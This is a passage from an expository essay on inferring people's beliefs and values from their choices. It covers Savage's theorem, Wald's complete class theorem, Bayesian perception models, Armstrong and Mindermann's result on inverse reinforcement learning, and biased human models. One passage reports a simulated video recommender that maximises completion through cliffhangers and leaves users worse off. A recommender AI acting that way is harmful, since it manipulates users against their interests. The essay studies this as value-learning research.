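Decision theorists knew of this problem long before psychologists began to fit Bayesian models. In 1954, Leonard Savage proved that if a person's preferences satisfy certain postulates, she chooses as if she assigned a single probability to every event and a utility to every consequence, and maximised expected utility. This seems to let an observer infer her beliefs from her bets.

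In *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, Baccelli (2017) examines this question using a case that Robert Aumann sketched in a letter to Savage. Mr Smith is a surgeon whose wife needs an operation that will either cure or kill her. She wants to know what he thinks her chances are, so a decision theorist offers him bets on the outcome. If she lives, $x has utility x for him. Baccelli varies the money's utility to him if she dies.

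Suppose he thinks she has an even chance of surviving, and that her death would make him more cautious, so that $x would be worth √x to him rather than x. He can bet either on her death or on a one-in-ten event that can happen only if she lives. For a prize of $100 he prefers to bet on the one-in-ten event, which has an expected utility of 10 against 5. For a prize of $9 he prefers to bet on her death, by 1.5 to 0.9. His choices seem to contradict each other about which event is more likely. If grief would instead turn him into an ascetic who prefers less money to more, his bets would imply that an impossible event is more likely than her death. Both cases violate one of Savage's postulates, so an observer can at least tell that something is wrong.

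Other reactions satisfy every postulate but still mislead about his beliefs. If money would mean nothing to him after her death, he has no reason to bet on her dying, so Savage's method gives her death a probability of zero even though he believes the chance is one half. If he would instead enjoy each dollar half as much after she died, the method gives her survival a probability of two-thirds, and Mrs Smith would think her husband more hopeful than he is.

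Edi Karni often points out that a person's preferences stay the same if we multiply the probability of each state by any positive function a(s), rescale the probabilities to add up to 1, and divide the utility of everything in that state by a(s). This is the exchange that Acerbi and colleagues describe, with φ₁ = a and φ₃ = 1/a up to a constant. Savage's probabilities are unique only if each outcome has the same utility in every state, and choices alone cannot show that it does. Baccelli concludes that bets support only one firm inference about beliefs, which is that a person who cares what he receives in some event gives that event a probability above zero.

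Savage responded by treating "$50 and she is alive" and "$50 and she is dead" as different consequences. Baccelli objects that the theory would then need Mr Smith's preferences over impossible acts, such as one that yields "$50 and she is alive" even if the operation fails.

Karni and David Schmeidler suggested asking Mr Smith a second set of questions, in which he compares lotteries over pairs such as "$50 and she is alive", with the probabilities stated. Because the questions supply the probabilities, his own beliefs play no part, and his answers reveal how much he values money in each state. The observer can then separate this utility from his ordinary bets to find his beliefs. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) proves that this works if both sets of preferences obey the usual axioms of expected utility and agree with each other within each state. But a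 related system relies on an arbitrary auxiliary probability and, according to *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000), does not guarantee a unique answer.

Nobody can offer Mr Smith a real lottery over his wife's survival, so the second set of answers consists of statements about hypothetical choices. Baccelli argues that any complete solution has to go beyond choices in this way. People who do not maximise expected utility may be exceptions. Mononen, in *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity*, shows that when people also react to not knowing the probabilities, their choices often do determine both their beliefs and their utilities. In this respect, the beliefs and utilities of a perfect expected-utility maximiser are harder to infer from choices.

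### What the complete class theorem guarantees

Researchers who model the brain as Bayesian often cite the complete class theorem, which Abraham Wald proved in the 1940s. It concerns decision rules, which specify what to do for each piece of evidence. A rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every state of the world and better in at least one. Wald showed that, for a given loss function and under some technical conditions, every admissible rule is the best rule for some prior.

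The proof is easiest to picture with two states. Each rule can be plotted as a point, with its expected loss in one state on the horizontal axis and its expected loss in the other on the vertical axis. Choosing between rules at random adds the points between them, so the points form a convex shape. An admissible rule lies on the lower-left edge, where a straight line can touch the shape without cutting into it. The slope of that line gives the ratio of the two prior probabilities. At a corner, lines with many different slopes can touch the same point, so many priors justify the same rule. *Admissibility and the Inverse Bayes Rule Map* describes how to distinguish estimators that are optimal under only one prior from those that are optimal under uncountably many.

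The theorem is of some use in the walker's case. If u is 0.64, noodles are better whether the café is open or closed, so going to the café is inadmissible and no belief could make it the best choice. If u is 1.92, a 30–70 split is optimal only if her belief is p ≈ 0.52, which makes the two places equally good. A learner that already knows u is 1.92 can therefore find a belief that makes her behaviour optimal. But this is no evidence that she holds that belief. The second reading, which combines the same u with some random error, gives her a belief of 0.3.

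Some papers overstate the theorem. *The Active Inference Model of Coherence Therapy* takes it to suggest that "for any behavior" some prior makes the behaviour optimal, including behaviour that harms the person. The walker with u = 0.64 is a counterexample. *Canonical neural networks perform active inference* applies the theorem more carefully, to an admissible rule together with a cost function. A researcher who can also choose the loss function can make any behaviour optimal, at least by setting the function to zero everywhere, a solution Ng and Russell had to rule out.

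*Observing the Observer (I)* tries to infer both a person's beliefs and her goals from her responses, and correctly notes that a solution exists but is not unique. This non-uniqueness is convenient for some purposes, and *What is value* uses it to replace cost functions with prior beliefs that produce the same behaviour.

The theorem can also serve as advice. The essay *Complete Class* treats it as a foundation for decision theory, since anyone who wants to avoid rules that do worse than an alternative in some states and better in none has a reason to choose as a Bayesian would. People may not choose that way, and an observer can't check whether someone's rule is admissible without first knowing her loss function.

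### Recovering the parts by varying the evidence

Beliefs and values respond differently to new evidence. Suppose that on some days the walker can see from her office that the café is open. If noodles are still worth 1 and β is still 2, she will go to the café on 33 per cent of those days on the first reading and 86 per cent on the second. Her choices on those days can therefore distinguish the two explanations, which more of the original data could not do.

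Wei and Hahn developed this idea for perception. Wei and Hahn (2024), in *The Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perceptual Decision*, reported that the prior and the loss can mimic each other, and that measurements at several levels of noise solve the problem. *Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Cognition* followed as a preprint in June 2025. The final version, by Hahn, Wang and Wei (2026), in *Identifiability of Bayesian models of perception*, replaces "cognition" in the title with a narrower word. (This is Michael Hahn, not the Hahn who wrote *The Bayesian boom*.) Their theorems assume the following:

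- The person estimates one quantity on a continuous scale, such as the angle of a line, and the experimenter knows the true value.
- The brain encodes the true value s as F(s) plus noise, as in Tong and colleagues' model. The noise is small and Gaussian, and F is the same at every noise level.
- F and the prior are smooth, and the prior is never zero, but they can otherwise have any shape.
- The person applies Bayes' rule and reports the estimate with the lowest expected loss, apart from symmetric errors of movement and occasional guesses.
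- The loss is the size of the error raised to some power k. The same k applies to every true value, and an overshoot costs as much as an undershoot of the same size.

The assumption about loss is the one that corresponds to values. When k = 2, the loss is squared error. A person with a large k cares little about small errors but tries very hard to avoid big ones.

One noise level is enough to recover the encoding, whatever k is, and also the prior if the experimenter knows k. If k is unknown, a person with prior π₁ and exponent k₁ gives the same responses, when noise is small, as a person with exponent k₂ and the prior

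π₂(s) ∝ π₁(s) · J(s)^((k₂ − k₁)/4)

where J(s) is the precision of the encoding at s. (When all errors cost the same, k counts as −1 in this formula.) Suppose the eye encodes upright lines with four times the precision of diagonal ones. Then someone with k = 2 who expects all angles equally is indistinguishable from someone with k = 6 who expects upright lines four times as often as diagonal ones.

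With two noise levels, the experimenter can recover the encoding, the prior and k in almost all cases, even without knowing how large either level is. This works because different combinations predict different changes in bias as noise increases. The exceptions have zero volume in the space of possible models, but they include a model that psychologists often use for time intervals, in which precision falls in proportion to length (Weber's law) and the prior is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Extra noise levels do not help with that model, so Hahn and colleagues propose first getting people used to a different range of intervals, which would change the prior.

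They tested the theory on an earlier experiment in which people saw tilted patterns for 20 to 1,000 milliseconds and reproduced the angle. With 2,000 trials at a single duration, the best and worst values of k usually differed by less than 5 points of log-likelihood, too little to choose between them. With the same number of trials split between two very different durations, the gap could exceed 20. Across all 9,936 trials, a high exponent, such as 8, fit better than the squared error that most researchers assume. In a time-interval experiment, as predicted, different loss functions fit equally well.

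Straub, Niehues and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Decision-Making Using Neural Amortized Bayesian Actors*, studied losses that this theory leaves out. They trained a neural network to approximate the best action for a Bayesian with any given prior, noise and loss, which made it practical to infer those quantities from actions. In one simulation, a person kept falling short of a target. She could have expected targets to be close or minded overshooting more than undershooting, and the method could not distinguish these explanations from 60 trials. Fixing either the prior or the loss at its true value made the estimate of the other more accurate.

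People may also fall short of a target to save effort. *Inferring perceptual decision making parameters from behavior in production and reproduction tasks* (Neupärtl and Rothkopf, 2021) had already included effort in the loss function, to allow for the possibility that a person who slides a puck too gently could be saving energy. Straub and colleagues simulated 45 trials at each of two levels of perceptual uncertainty and recovered both the prior mean and the cost of effort precisely. With 90 trials at either level alone, the two remained confounded. Straub and colleagues did not report the same test for the asymmetric cost.

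Data from real people were less tidy. For one person who threw bean bags at targets, the inferred prior mean was close to the true average distance under every cost function tested. For another, who had to push with a given force, the inferred prior depended heavily on the assumed cost function. The best-fitting cost function combined absolute error with effort. A researcher who had considered only one kind of cost could not have seen that the inferred belief depended on that choice.

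### From perception to values

Perception experiments have an advantage over studies of values because everyone agrees on the goal. The best report of a line's angle is its true angle, so the loss function only has to describe how much errors of different sizes matter. Hahn and colleagues recover the single exponent that determines this. A learner inferring the walker's values must first find out which outcome she wants.

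Their assumption that loss is the same in every state also excludes the case that causes trouble in Savage's framework. Suppose errors about upright lines matter twice as much to one observer as errors about diagonal ones. A second observer cares equally about both, but believes the ratio of upright to diagonal lines is twice what the first observer believes. If both minimise expected loss, they give the same reports at every noise level, because the multipliers φ₁ and φ₃ do not depend on the noise. An experimenter using the theorem would mistake the first observer's concern for a belief. Varying the evidence solves the problem only if the experimenter can already rule out such a concern, which is easier for the angles of lines than for a wife's survival.

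The claim that exceptions are rare may also not apply to real people. The proof treats the prior and the encoding as if they were drawn independently at random. But Hahn and colleagues find that the eye's precision for different angles closely follows how common those angles are in natural scenes, as it would if the visual system had adapted to them. Where learning or evolution links parts of the mind, real people may be among the exceptions even though the set of exceptions has zero volume.

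*Bayesian Identification*, in the *American Economic Review*, proves that random choices can reveal both beliefs and state-dependent utilities if the observer records them under two information conditions, one strictly more informative than the other. If the observer knows how the signals work, one condition is enough. Information helps because a Bayesian's beliefs after receiving it must average out to her prior, and a wrong prior will usually fail that test.

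The test assumes that news arrives as often as the person expects. This assumption fails for a walker who believes that the café opens on three days in ten but sees its lights on nine mornings in ten, until she corrects her belief. The learner also has to know how the frequency of her visits depends on their expected reward. The predictions of 33 and 86 per cent are both based on the Boltzmann rule with β = 2, and a different decision rule would give different numbers for the same beliefs and values.

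## Telling values apart from an unknown decision procedure

Every estimate of the walker's values so far has assumed a decision rule. Suppose the learner drops that assumption but knows how the walker's surroundings work and what she would do in every situation she could ever face. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) concluded that such a learner could still infer nothing about her reward function, and that preferring simple explanations, the usual remedy, would not help.

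### Any reward function fits any behaviour

In their setting, a reward function R assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each state, and a policy π specifies one action for each state. A state can include the person's whole history, so the setting also covers people who learn. A planner p can be any function from reward functions to policies, however irrational. A planner-reward pair (p, R) is compatible with π if p(R) = π.

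Their first theorem states that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. The proof takes two lines:

Let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives.
Then p(R) = π.

The second half of the theorem is that for every planner p and every policy π that p can produce, some R satisfies p(R) = π. This is true by the definition of "can produce". So the walker's behaviour rules out no reward functions, and only those planners that could never have produced that behaviour, such as one that always picks noodles.

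The same gap appears in Bayes' rule. The likelihood of a policy under a reward function is

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) · P(p)

where the sum runs over planners. Without a prior P(p) over planners, the likelihood has no value. The calculation that gave u ≈ 0.64 worked because the learner had put all of P(p) on one planner, with β = 2 and a belief of 0.9. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as a case of David Hume's point that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is.

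### Why this is worse than ordinary ambiguity

Ng and Russell recognized that many reward functions can make the same policy optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divided that ambiguity into two kinds. Representational ambiguity is harmless because it concerns only the zero point and unit of the reward scale. Experimental ambiguity arises because the agent may never face a choice in a single environment that reveals its preferences. Amin and Singh proved that, unless the agent is indifferent to everything, a learner who can design the environments can remove experimental ambiguity using a number of environments that grows only logarithmically with the number of states.

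Noise in the choices makes little difference, provided that the learner knows what kind of noise it is. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly what remains unknown when a person is Boltzmann-rational and the learner has unlimited data. For instance, the learner can't distinguish between reward functions that divide an action's reward differently among its possible outcomes but keep the same average. But every reward function that fits ranks all policies in the same order, so the learner can serve the person perfectly well in that environment. The guarantee fails if the learner uses the reward function in another environment, even one that differs only slightly.

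These results assume a known planner. When the planner is unknown, extra environments don't help, because two planner-reward pairs with opposite reward functions can predict the same behaviour in all of them.

A learner in this position may be unable to find a policy that does tolerably well whatever the person values. A policy's regret is the reward it forgoes compared with the best policy. Armstrong and Mindermann state that for any policy the learner follows, some reward function gives that policy at least half of the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function.

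To see why, choose the R with the widest gap between the best possible total reward, M, and the worst, m. The learner's policy earns some total v in between, so its regret is M − v. Under −R every total changes sign, so the best possible total is −m, the learner earns −v, and its regret is v − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more. Suppose a program orders the walker's lunch, and noodles are worth 1 to her and the café −1, or else the reverse. Ordering noodles every day risks a regret of 2 per lunch. Tossing a coin gives an expected regret of 1 per lunch in either case, and no other rule guarantees less.

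Tom Everitt and colleagues had already proved this bound in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), for a robot whose reward signal may be faulty. A robot that gets a suspiciously high reward reading in the shower might switch to baking cakes, but the reading for baking could be the faulty one. The unknown fault corresponds to the unknown planner. In the reviews published by NeurIPS (2018), one referee of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper made this point and advised them to give less space to the bound and more to their argument about simplicity.

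### Explanations that always fit

Suppose the café is now open every day and the walker knows it. When she is calm at lunchtime she goes to the café, and when she is rushed she goes to the noodle bar. A friend might say that she prefers the café but falls back on habit under pressure. The table lists this explanation and four others, all of which fit her behaviour exactly. It gives the reward for the café first, then the reward for the noodle bar.

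| Explanation | Reward when calm | Reward when rushed | Planner | What a program serving this reward would order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The friend's | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | highest reward when calm, noodles when rushed | café every day |
| Indifferent | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | café when calm, noodles when rushed, whatever the reward | anything |
| Greedy | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | highest immediate reward | what she would have chosen |
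| Anti-greedy | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | lowest immediate reward | the opposite of what she would have chosen |
| The friend's, reversed | −1, 0 | −1, 0 | lowest reward when calm, noodles when rushed | noodles every day |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy pairs degenerate. Each can be built for any policy π. The indifferent planner returns π and goes with a reward of zero for everything. The greedy planner goes with the reward function

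R_π(s, a) = 1 if a = π(s), and 0 otherwise

which rewards the person for doing whatever she does. The anti-greedy pair reverses both parts. If the learner discovers how she behaves in a third state, such as when she has a visitor, each degenerate pair simply takes in the new fact.

A program that relies on the greedy pair can leave people worse off, even though it gives them what they would have picked anyway. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, simulated video recommendations for 150 users who responded both to what they enjoyed and to tricks such as cliffhangers. When a system that knew everything about a user chose the video he was most likely to finish, he finished it about 77 per cent of the time, but his reward was −2.4, where 0 is the reward for doing something else. Choosing by enjoyment alone raised his reward to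 about +3, though he finished only 46 per cent of the time. The sizes of these effects come from the simulation's design, which gave tricks as much influence as enjoyment.

### Why simplicity does not rule them out

Many far-fetched hypotheses fit the data scientists have, and scientists usually discard them as needlessly complicated. The most general way to formalise this preference for simplicity uses Kolmogorov complexity (K), the length in bits of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object. A standard simplicity prior halves the probability of a hypothesis for each extra bit of K.

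Take any pair (p, R) that is compatible with π. A program that outputs the pair needs only one further instruction, "apply p to R", to output π. So the policy can't be much more complex than the pair:

K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + a

where a is the length of that instruction. In the other direction, a program that outputs π needs only a few more instructions to output a degenerate pair. For the indifferent pair, they are "ignore the reward and follow π" and "set every reward to zero". If b is the length of these additions, then

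K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(π) + b ≤ K(p, R) + a + b

This holds for every compatible pair, including the simplest, so the degenerate pairs are at most a few instructions longer than the simplest explanation of any person's behaviour.

The reversed pair is even easier to construct. Armstrong and Mindermann define the planner −p as the one that flips the sign of a reward function and then does what p would do with it, so (−p)(R) = p(−R). It follows that (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π. The pair (−p, −R) therefore fits whenever (p, R) does, and their descriptions differ in length by at most two minus signs.

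Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion that a simplicity prior would favour the degenerate pairs also requires the pair that people would consider reasonable to be substantially longer. They conjecture that it is, and their arguments are mostly qualitative. A reasonable pair has to specify the size of every bias. In one well-known experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The pair would have to include how much stronger it is for each person. None of the three degenerate pairs needs this information, because the person never errs in two of them and always errs in the third.

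People also judge rationality differently, in ways that a policy doesn't settle. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, and people who discuss a famous puzzle about gambles disagree over which answer is rational and sometimes change their minds when they hear the other side. A reasonable pair must encode a position on such matters, which takes extra bits. Finally, Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple recipe for inferring values from behaviour.

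### How well the argument holds up

Program length depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the single character "0" stands for the walker's reasonable pair and every other pair takes a million characters. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and limit their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which the conversions above are short, adding at most c bits. A NeurIPS referee complained that the submitted version gave no upper limit for c, and that if c were large, an enormous number of pairs would count as "among the simplest". The referee also found the assumption about the reasonable pair unjustified, but raised the paper's score after reading the authors' explanation.

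The constant matters because a simplicity prior is very sensitive to length. With c = 20, a degenerate pair could be a million times less probable than the reasonable one and still count as about equally simple. In most of science, enough data would outweigh a difference in probability of that size, in either direction. Here all compatible pairs predict the same actions, so no further behaviour can change the odds, and any initial advantage the language gives one pair is permanent. For the reversed pair, that advantage seems unrelated to the person's values, since a loop that finds the lowest number is as short as one that finds the highest.

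The conjecture is the weakest step. A person's behaviour is complicated, and the shortest program that generates it might work by computing what she wants and then how she goes about getting it. The degenerate pairs would then have to contain the reasonable pair, making them slightly longer. The arguments for the conjecture show that a reasonable pair is complex, but not that it is more complex than the shortest program for the policy. Gorman and Armstrong put the claim as an inequality between entropies, H(R, p) > H(π), meaning that someone unsure about both the pair and the policy has more to learn about the pair. That is true whenever several pairs share a policy, but it doesn't determine which of them has the shortest program.

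Changing the measure of simplicity does not obviously help. Armstrong and Mindermann show that if the measure also counts running time, the indifferent pair is still about as complex as the policy, and so are the greedy and anti-greedy pairs if planners can read the program that computes the reward. Penalising only the reward function's complexity favours the indifferent pair, whose reward is zero, and penalising only the planner's favours the greedy one. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but a degenerate pair that is indifferent in some states and greedy in the rest could still meet the requirement. Armstrong gave a shorter version of the argument in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for safety researchers. In his introduction to it, Rohin Shah cautions that the proof is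 specific to Kolmogorov complexity, though he takes it as a sign that the other complexity penalties used in machine learning would fail too.

One might also object that the argument proves too much. A physicist could "explain" the history of the universe with a law that says only that those events happen, and nobody concludes that physics is impossible. In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong replies that when two physical theories make identical predictions, it makes no practical difference which we use. But two reward functions that predict the same lunches can call for opposite orders. His post on preferences as an instinctive stance draws a related distinction between attributing beliefs and desires to things in order to predict them, as the philosopher Daniel Dennett described, and attributing preferences to people in order to satisfy them, as a learner does.

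This reply doesn't fully answer the comparison, because physicists also want to know what would have happened under other conditions, and they can't work that out from a law that merely lists events. But physicists can set up new conditions and watch the same laws operate, whereas a learner can't give the walker different values and watch the same planner work on them. An experimenter who pays people for correct answers comes close to doing this, but has to assume that they want the money.

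### Looking inside the head

The theorems allow only the policy as evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example where examining the mechanism reveals more. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house, which loses only if he holds the other two tens. Her cards suggest that she will almost certainly win, but Bob's confident play suggests that she will probably lose, and she calls. She may want his money and be relying on the cards, or she may be in love with him, hope to flatter him by losing, and be relying on his behaviour. Both explain her call, though the two reward functions are exact opposites. If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code to see whether she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above a half, or estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls when it is below a half.

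Reading the code works only if a variable named "chance of winning" really represents that, and brains have no named variables. Armstrong developed this point in a later talk, using a diagram of an agent whose observations feed its knowledge, whose knowledge influences its preferences, and whose knowledge and preferences together determine its actions. He argued that if someone erased the labels, the diagram would still make sense with "knowledge" and "preferences" swapped. Daniel Filan, from the audience, objected that we ordinarily mean more by a preference than anything in the head that affects decisions. Armstrong agreed that the theory needs a richer notion, and said that even his loose assumptions about structure had ruled out a huge number of possibilities, though nowhere near enough.

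The theorems treat a planner as only a table of inputs and outputs, so, as Filan's objection shows, they don't show that a brain scan would be useless. If a scan showed the walker's brain comparing the two lunches before she set off, the indifferent planner would be a poor description of how she decides. But the scan wouldn't show whether the signal that favours noodles when she is rushed is part of what she values or part of how she makes mistakes.

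### Starting from realistic planners

A prior over realistic planners gets around the theorems because it supplies the missing P(p). *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) gives an example in a restricted setting, where a person makes a series of yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty and the learner infers how she weighs one kind of mistake against the other. The paper proves that the learner can identify this weighting exactly under certain conditions, even if the person's decisions are not optimal.

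Commenters on Armstrong's forum post wanted to do something similar for behaviour in general. One suggested that the planner should be quick to compute and much better than chance at achieving R, and that R should be simple. In the lunch example, the competence requirement rules out the indifferent, anti-greedy and reversed pairs. The greedy pair meets it fully, since it treats every lunch as a success. It does worse only on simplicity, because its reward changes with her mood while the friend's version always favours the café. The learner then has to decide how many mistakes to accept in return for a simpler reward function, which it can't learn from her lunches.

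Another commenter said he had picked up a knife in his kitchen and made a sandwich instead of stabbing himself, and he thought this was enough to reject the idea that he always acts against his own wishes. Armstrong agreed that such cases are easy to reject one at a time. But he argued that many wrong reward functions simpler than the right one would remain, and that adding enough examples to exclude them would amount to writing the right one by hand. The commenter thought a few simple tests would rule out whole regions of bad candidates. They did not settle the matter. Assuming that people are good at getting what they want can also mislead a learner. If people are unknowingly making the future worse, the learner will infer that they want a worse future.

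Paul Christiano had reached a similar view less formally. In his "easy goal inference problem", the learner has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He considered even this version far from solved. In narrow domains such as driving from one place to another, people are nearly rational and a simple model of their errors is good enough. He doubted that such a model would work for designing a city or running a company.

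Christiano argues that accuracy is the wrong standard for a model of a person, because a perfectly accurate one lets a program imitate her, mistakes included. To do better than she does, the program needs a model of her errors that distinguishes the behaviour to keep from the behaviour to discard. Christiano calls this error model "the main affair", and better prediction can't provide it.

### What a normative assumption adds

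Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs at least one normative assumption, an assumption about a person's values or mistakes that can't be learned from behaviour alone. We constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and our judgements often agree. Since the theorems apply to us as much as to any machine, we must be relying on more than observation. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people already share many normative assumptions.

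Gorman and Armstrong compare normative assumptions to the labels on some of a machine-learning system's training examples. One of their examples is that a person who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. Other assumptions rank moral values above matters of taste, or discount prejudices that a person would rather not have. Gorman and Armstrong think a full list would be far too long to write by hand, and that programmers often add assumptions without noticing. In his talk, Armstrong imagined a programmer whose clickbait filter blocks an article that is "obviously" not clickbait. The programmer fixes this as a bug, but the fix puts his own values into the system, and it works only because his users' values resemble his.

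The learner might assume that any lunch the walker regrets by the evening was a mistake. If she regrets her rushed noodles, this assumption is enough to reject the greedy pair. Whether the assumption is a good one is a question for ethics as well as psychology. Her complaints can't justify it on their own, because complaining is behaviour too, and under the greedy pair she wants noodles at noon and wants to complain about them at six.

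## What goes wrong when systematic error is treated as noise

Most methods for inferring values rely on β to account for people's mistakes, which assumes that the mistakes are random. Even when that is true, the estimate depends heavily on the size of β. For the walker who goes to the café on 30 days in 100 and believes it is open with probability 0.9, the best estimate is

u = (1 − 0.847/β) / 0.9

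This gives u ≈ 0.17 for β = 1, 0.64 for β = 2 and 1.02 for β = 10. A learner that models her as very erratic (β = 1) infers that she hardly likes the café, since someone so erratic would often go there anyway. A learner that models her as careful (β = 10) infers that she likes the café slightly more than the noodle bar but usually stays away because of the one-in-ten risk that it is closed. If β is below about 0.85, the estimate is negative, which would mean that she prefers finding the café closed to eating there.

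By all these estimates, noodles are the better choice when she sets out. Under the Boltzmann rule, noise can bring the choice between two options closer to an even split, but it cannot make a person choose the worse option more often than the better one. So if a person makes the same mistake more than half the time, the learner will take it for a preference.

Suppose the café is really worth 1.5 to the walker. On 55 days in 100 she goes to the noodle bar out of habit, without considering the café. On the other 45 she chooses by the Boltzmann rule with β = 2 and goes to the café on about 30 of them. The record again shows 30 café days and 70 noodle days, and the learner again estimates u at 0.64. Ten thousand more lunches would only make the learner more confident in that estimate, because u = 0.64 reproduces the 30–70 split exactly.

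### Biases as changes to the Bellman equation

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured how much harm this kind of mistake does. They simulated the people, because checking an inference about a real person would require knowing her true values in advance. Their starting point was the Bellman equation, which describes how a perfect planner values a situation s:

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [r(s, a, s′) + γ · V(s′)]

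For each action a, the planner considers every situation s′ that might follow. It adds the immediate reward r to the discounted value of s′, then averages these totals, weighting each by its probability under P. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the value of later rewards. The value of s is the highest of these averages. Because V appears on both sides of the equation, a computer starts with a guess for V and applies the equation repeatedly until the values settle.

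Chan and colleagues changed one part of the equation at a time to represent eight kinds of error:

| Part of the equation | Change | Error it represents |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of the best action | a noisy choice with parameter β | random error |
| Probabilities P | more or less extreme, or tilted towards good or bad outcomes | illusion of control; optimism or pessimism |
| Reward r | losses weigh differently from gains, and large amounts count for less than their full size | loss aversion |
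| Sum of present and future reward | the largest single reward replaces the total | judging an experience by its peak |
| Discount factor γ | later rewards lose value too quickly, or count for nothing after a set number of steps (three versions) | short-sightedness |

The experiment used 20 randomly generated decision problems, each with 10 situations and two actions. Three of the situations carried rewards, each of which could be any of four sizes, so there were 64 candidate reward functions. The learner watched a simulated person for up to 30 steps and computed an exact posterior. Its score was the log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward function, so lower scores are better. If all 64 candidates are equally probable, a learner that ignores the behaviour scores ln 64 ≈ 4.16. A learner that is confident and wrong can do much worse, scoring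 13.8 if it gives the true reward function a probability of one in a million.

When the learner treated biased people as Boltzmann-rational with β = 10, its inferences could be worse than its prior. Chan and colleagues illustrate why with a small grid with one reward nearby and another further away. A person who looks only four steps ahead never considers the distant reward, so she walks to the near one. The learner models her as having weighed both, so it infers that the near reward is worth almost as much to her as the distant one, or more.

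Chan and colleagues' other main result, which they did not expect, was that seven of the eight kinds of error could improve the learner's inferences, compared with learning from a perfectly rational person, if the learner knew the bias and its strength. Loss aversion was the exception, and a certain degree of optimism helped most. A perfectly rational person's choices show which option is best but not by how much. If the walker were perfectly rational, she would go to the café every day whether u was 1.2 or 2. With β = 2, she would go on 54 days in 100 if u was 1.2 and 83 if it was 2, so a learner that knew β could tell the two apart. Chan and colleagues proved that in some problems noisy choices reveal the reward function completely, while perfectly rational ones reveal nothing about it.

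Short-sightedness had a similar effect in a driving simulation, where the learner had to infer how much a driver cared about speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars under all four candidate reward functions. One who planned only three steps ahead also merged if he cared little about speed, but tried to overtake the front car by going off the road if he cared enough. With four equally probable candidates, a learner with no further information scores ln 4 ≈ 1.386, and one that has narrowed them down to two scores ln 2 ≈ 0.693. The learner scored 1.383 with the far-sighted driver and 0.690 with the short-sighted one, who drove worse but revealed more about what he wanted.

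This advantage depends on the learner knowing how far ahead the driver plans. In the random problems, a learner that knew the type of bias but not its strength still did better in many cases than one that assumed Boltzmann noise. So did a learner that mistook one form of short-sightedness for another. But a learner observing a real person isn't told her type of bias, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems show that it can't infer this from her behaviour alone.

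### How close the model has to be

No model of a person will ever be exactly right, so it matters whether a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred values. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that it can, and then gave conditions under which it can't. They measured the error in the model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's true policy π* and the policy π̃ that the learner assumes:

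D(π* ‖ π̃) = Σ π*(a) · ln(π*(a) / π̃(a))

The divergence is zero when the two policies agree. It is large when the person often does things that the learner considers improbable.

Their first theorem applies when actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel. For any assumed model and any set of observed actions, they construct a person whose policy is as close to the model as one likes, but whose true reward function is very far from the one the learner infers. The observed actions are also the most likely ones for that person. According to the theorem, the squared error exceeds half the largest squared distance between any two candidates. (If the learner's estimate falls in the middle of the range, the construction guarantees only about a quarter, which is still a large error.)

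Hong and colleagues give an example in which a person sets a dial between 0 and 1, and her favourite setting is θ. The learner assumes Boltzmann noise, sees the dial at 1, and infers that θ is close to 1. In fact θ is close to 0, and people with such a low θ are a billion times more likely to choose a setting in a tiny interval around 1 than the Boltzmann model predicts. The interval can be so narrow that they still hardly ever choose a setting inside it, which keeps the divergence between the model and their actual behaviour small. The learner goes wrong because the one action it saw happened to fall in that interval. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, since the person's bias would have to affect exactly the actions that end up in the data.

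Their second theorem limits the error. If θ* stands for the numbers that define the true reward function and θ̃ for the learner's estimate of them, then

average of ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · average of D(π* ‖ π̃)

The average on the left is over possible sets of data, and the one on the right is over the situations the person visits. For the theorem, Hong and colleagues assume that a single reward function fits the data best when the learner uses the true model. They also assume that both the true policy and the learner's model are strongly log-concave, which means that the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against θ, curves downwards everywhere at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature c.

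The bound is easiest to explain with unlimited data, where only the learner's model has to be log-concave. The learner picks the θ̃ that makes the data most probable. The true θ* predicts the data worse than θ̃ does, but by at most D in average log-probability, because nothing predicts the data better than the person's actual policy. Log-concavity means the average log-probability falls by at least (c/2) · ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² from θ̃ to θ*. So (c/2) · ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² is at most D, which rearranges to the bound.

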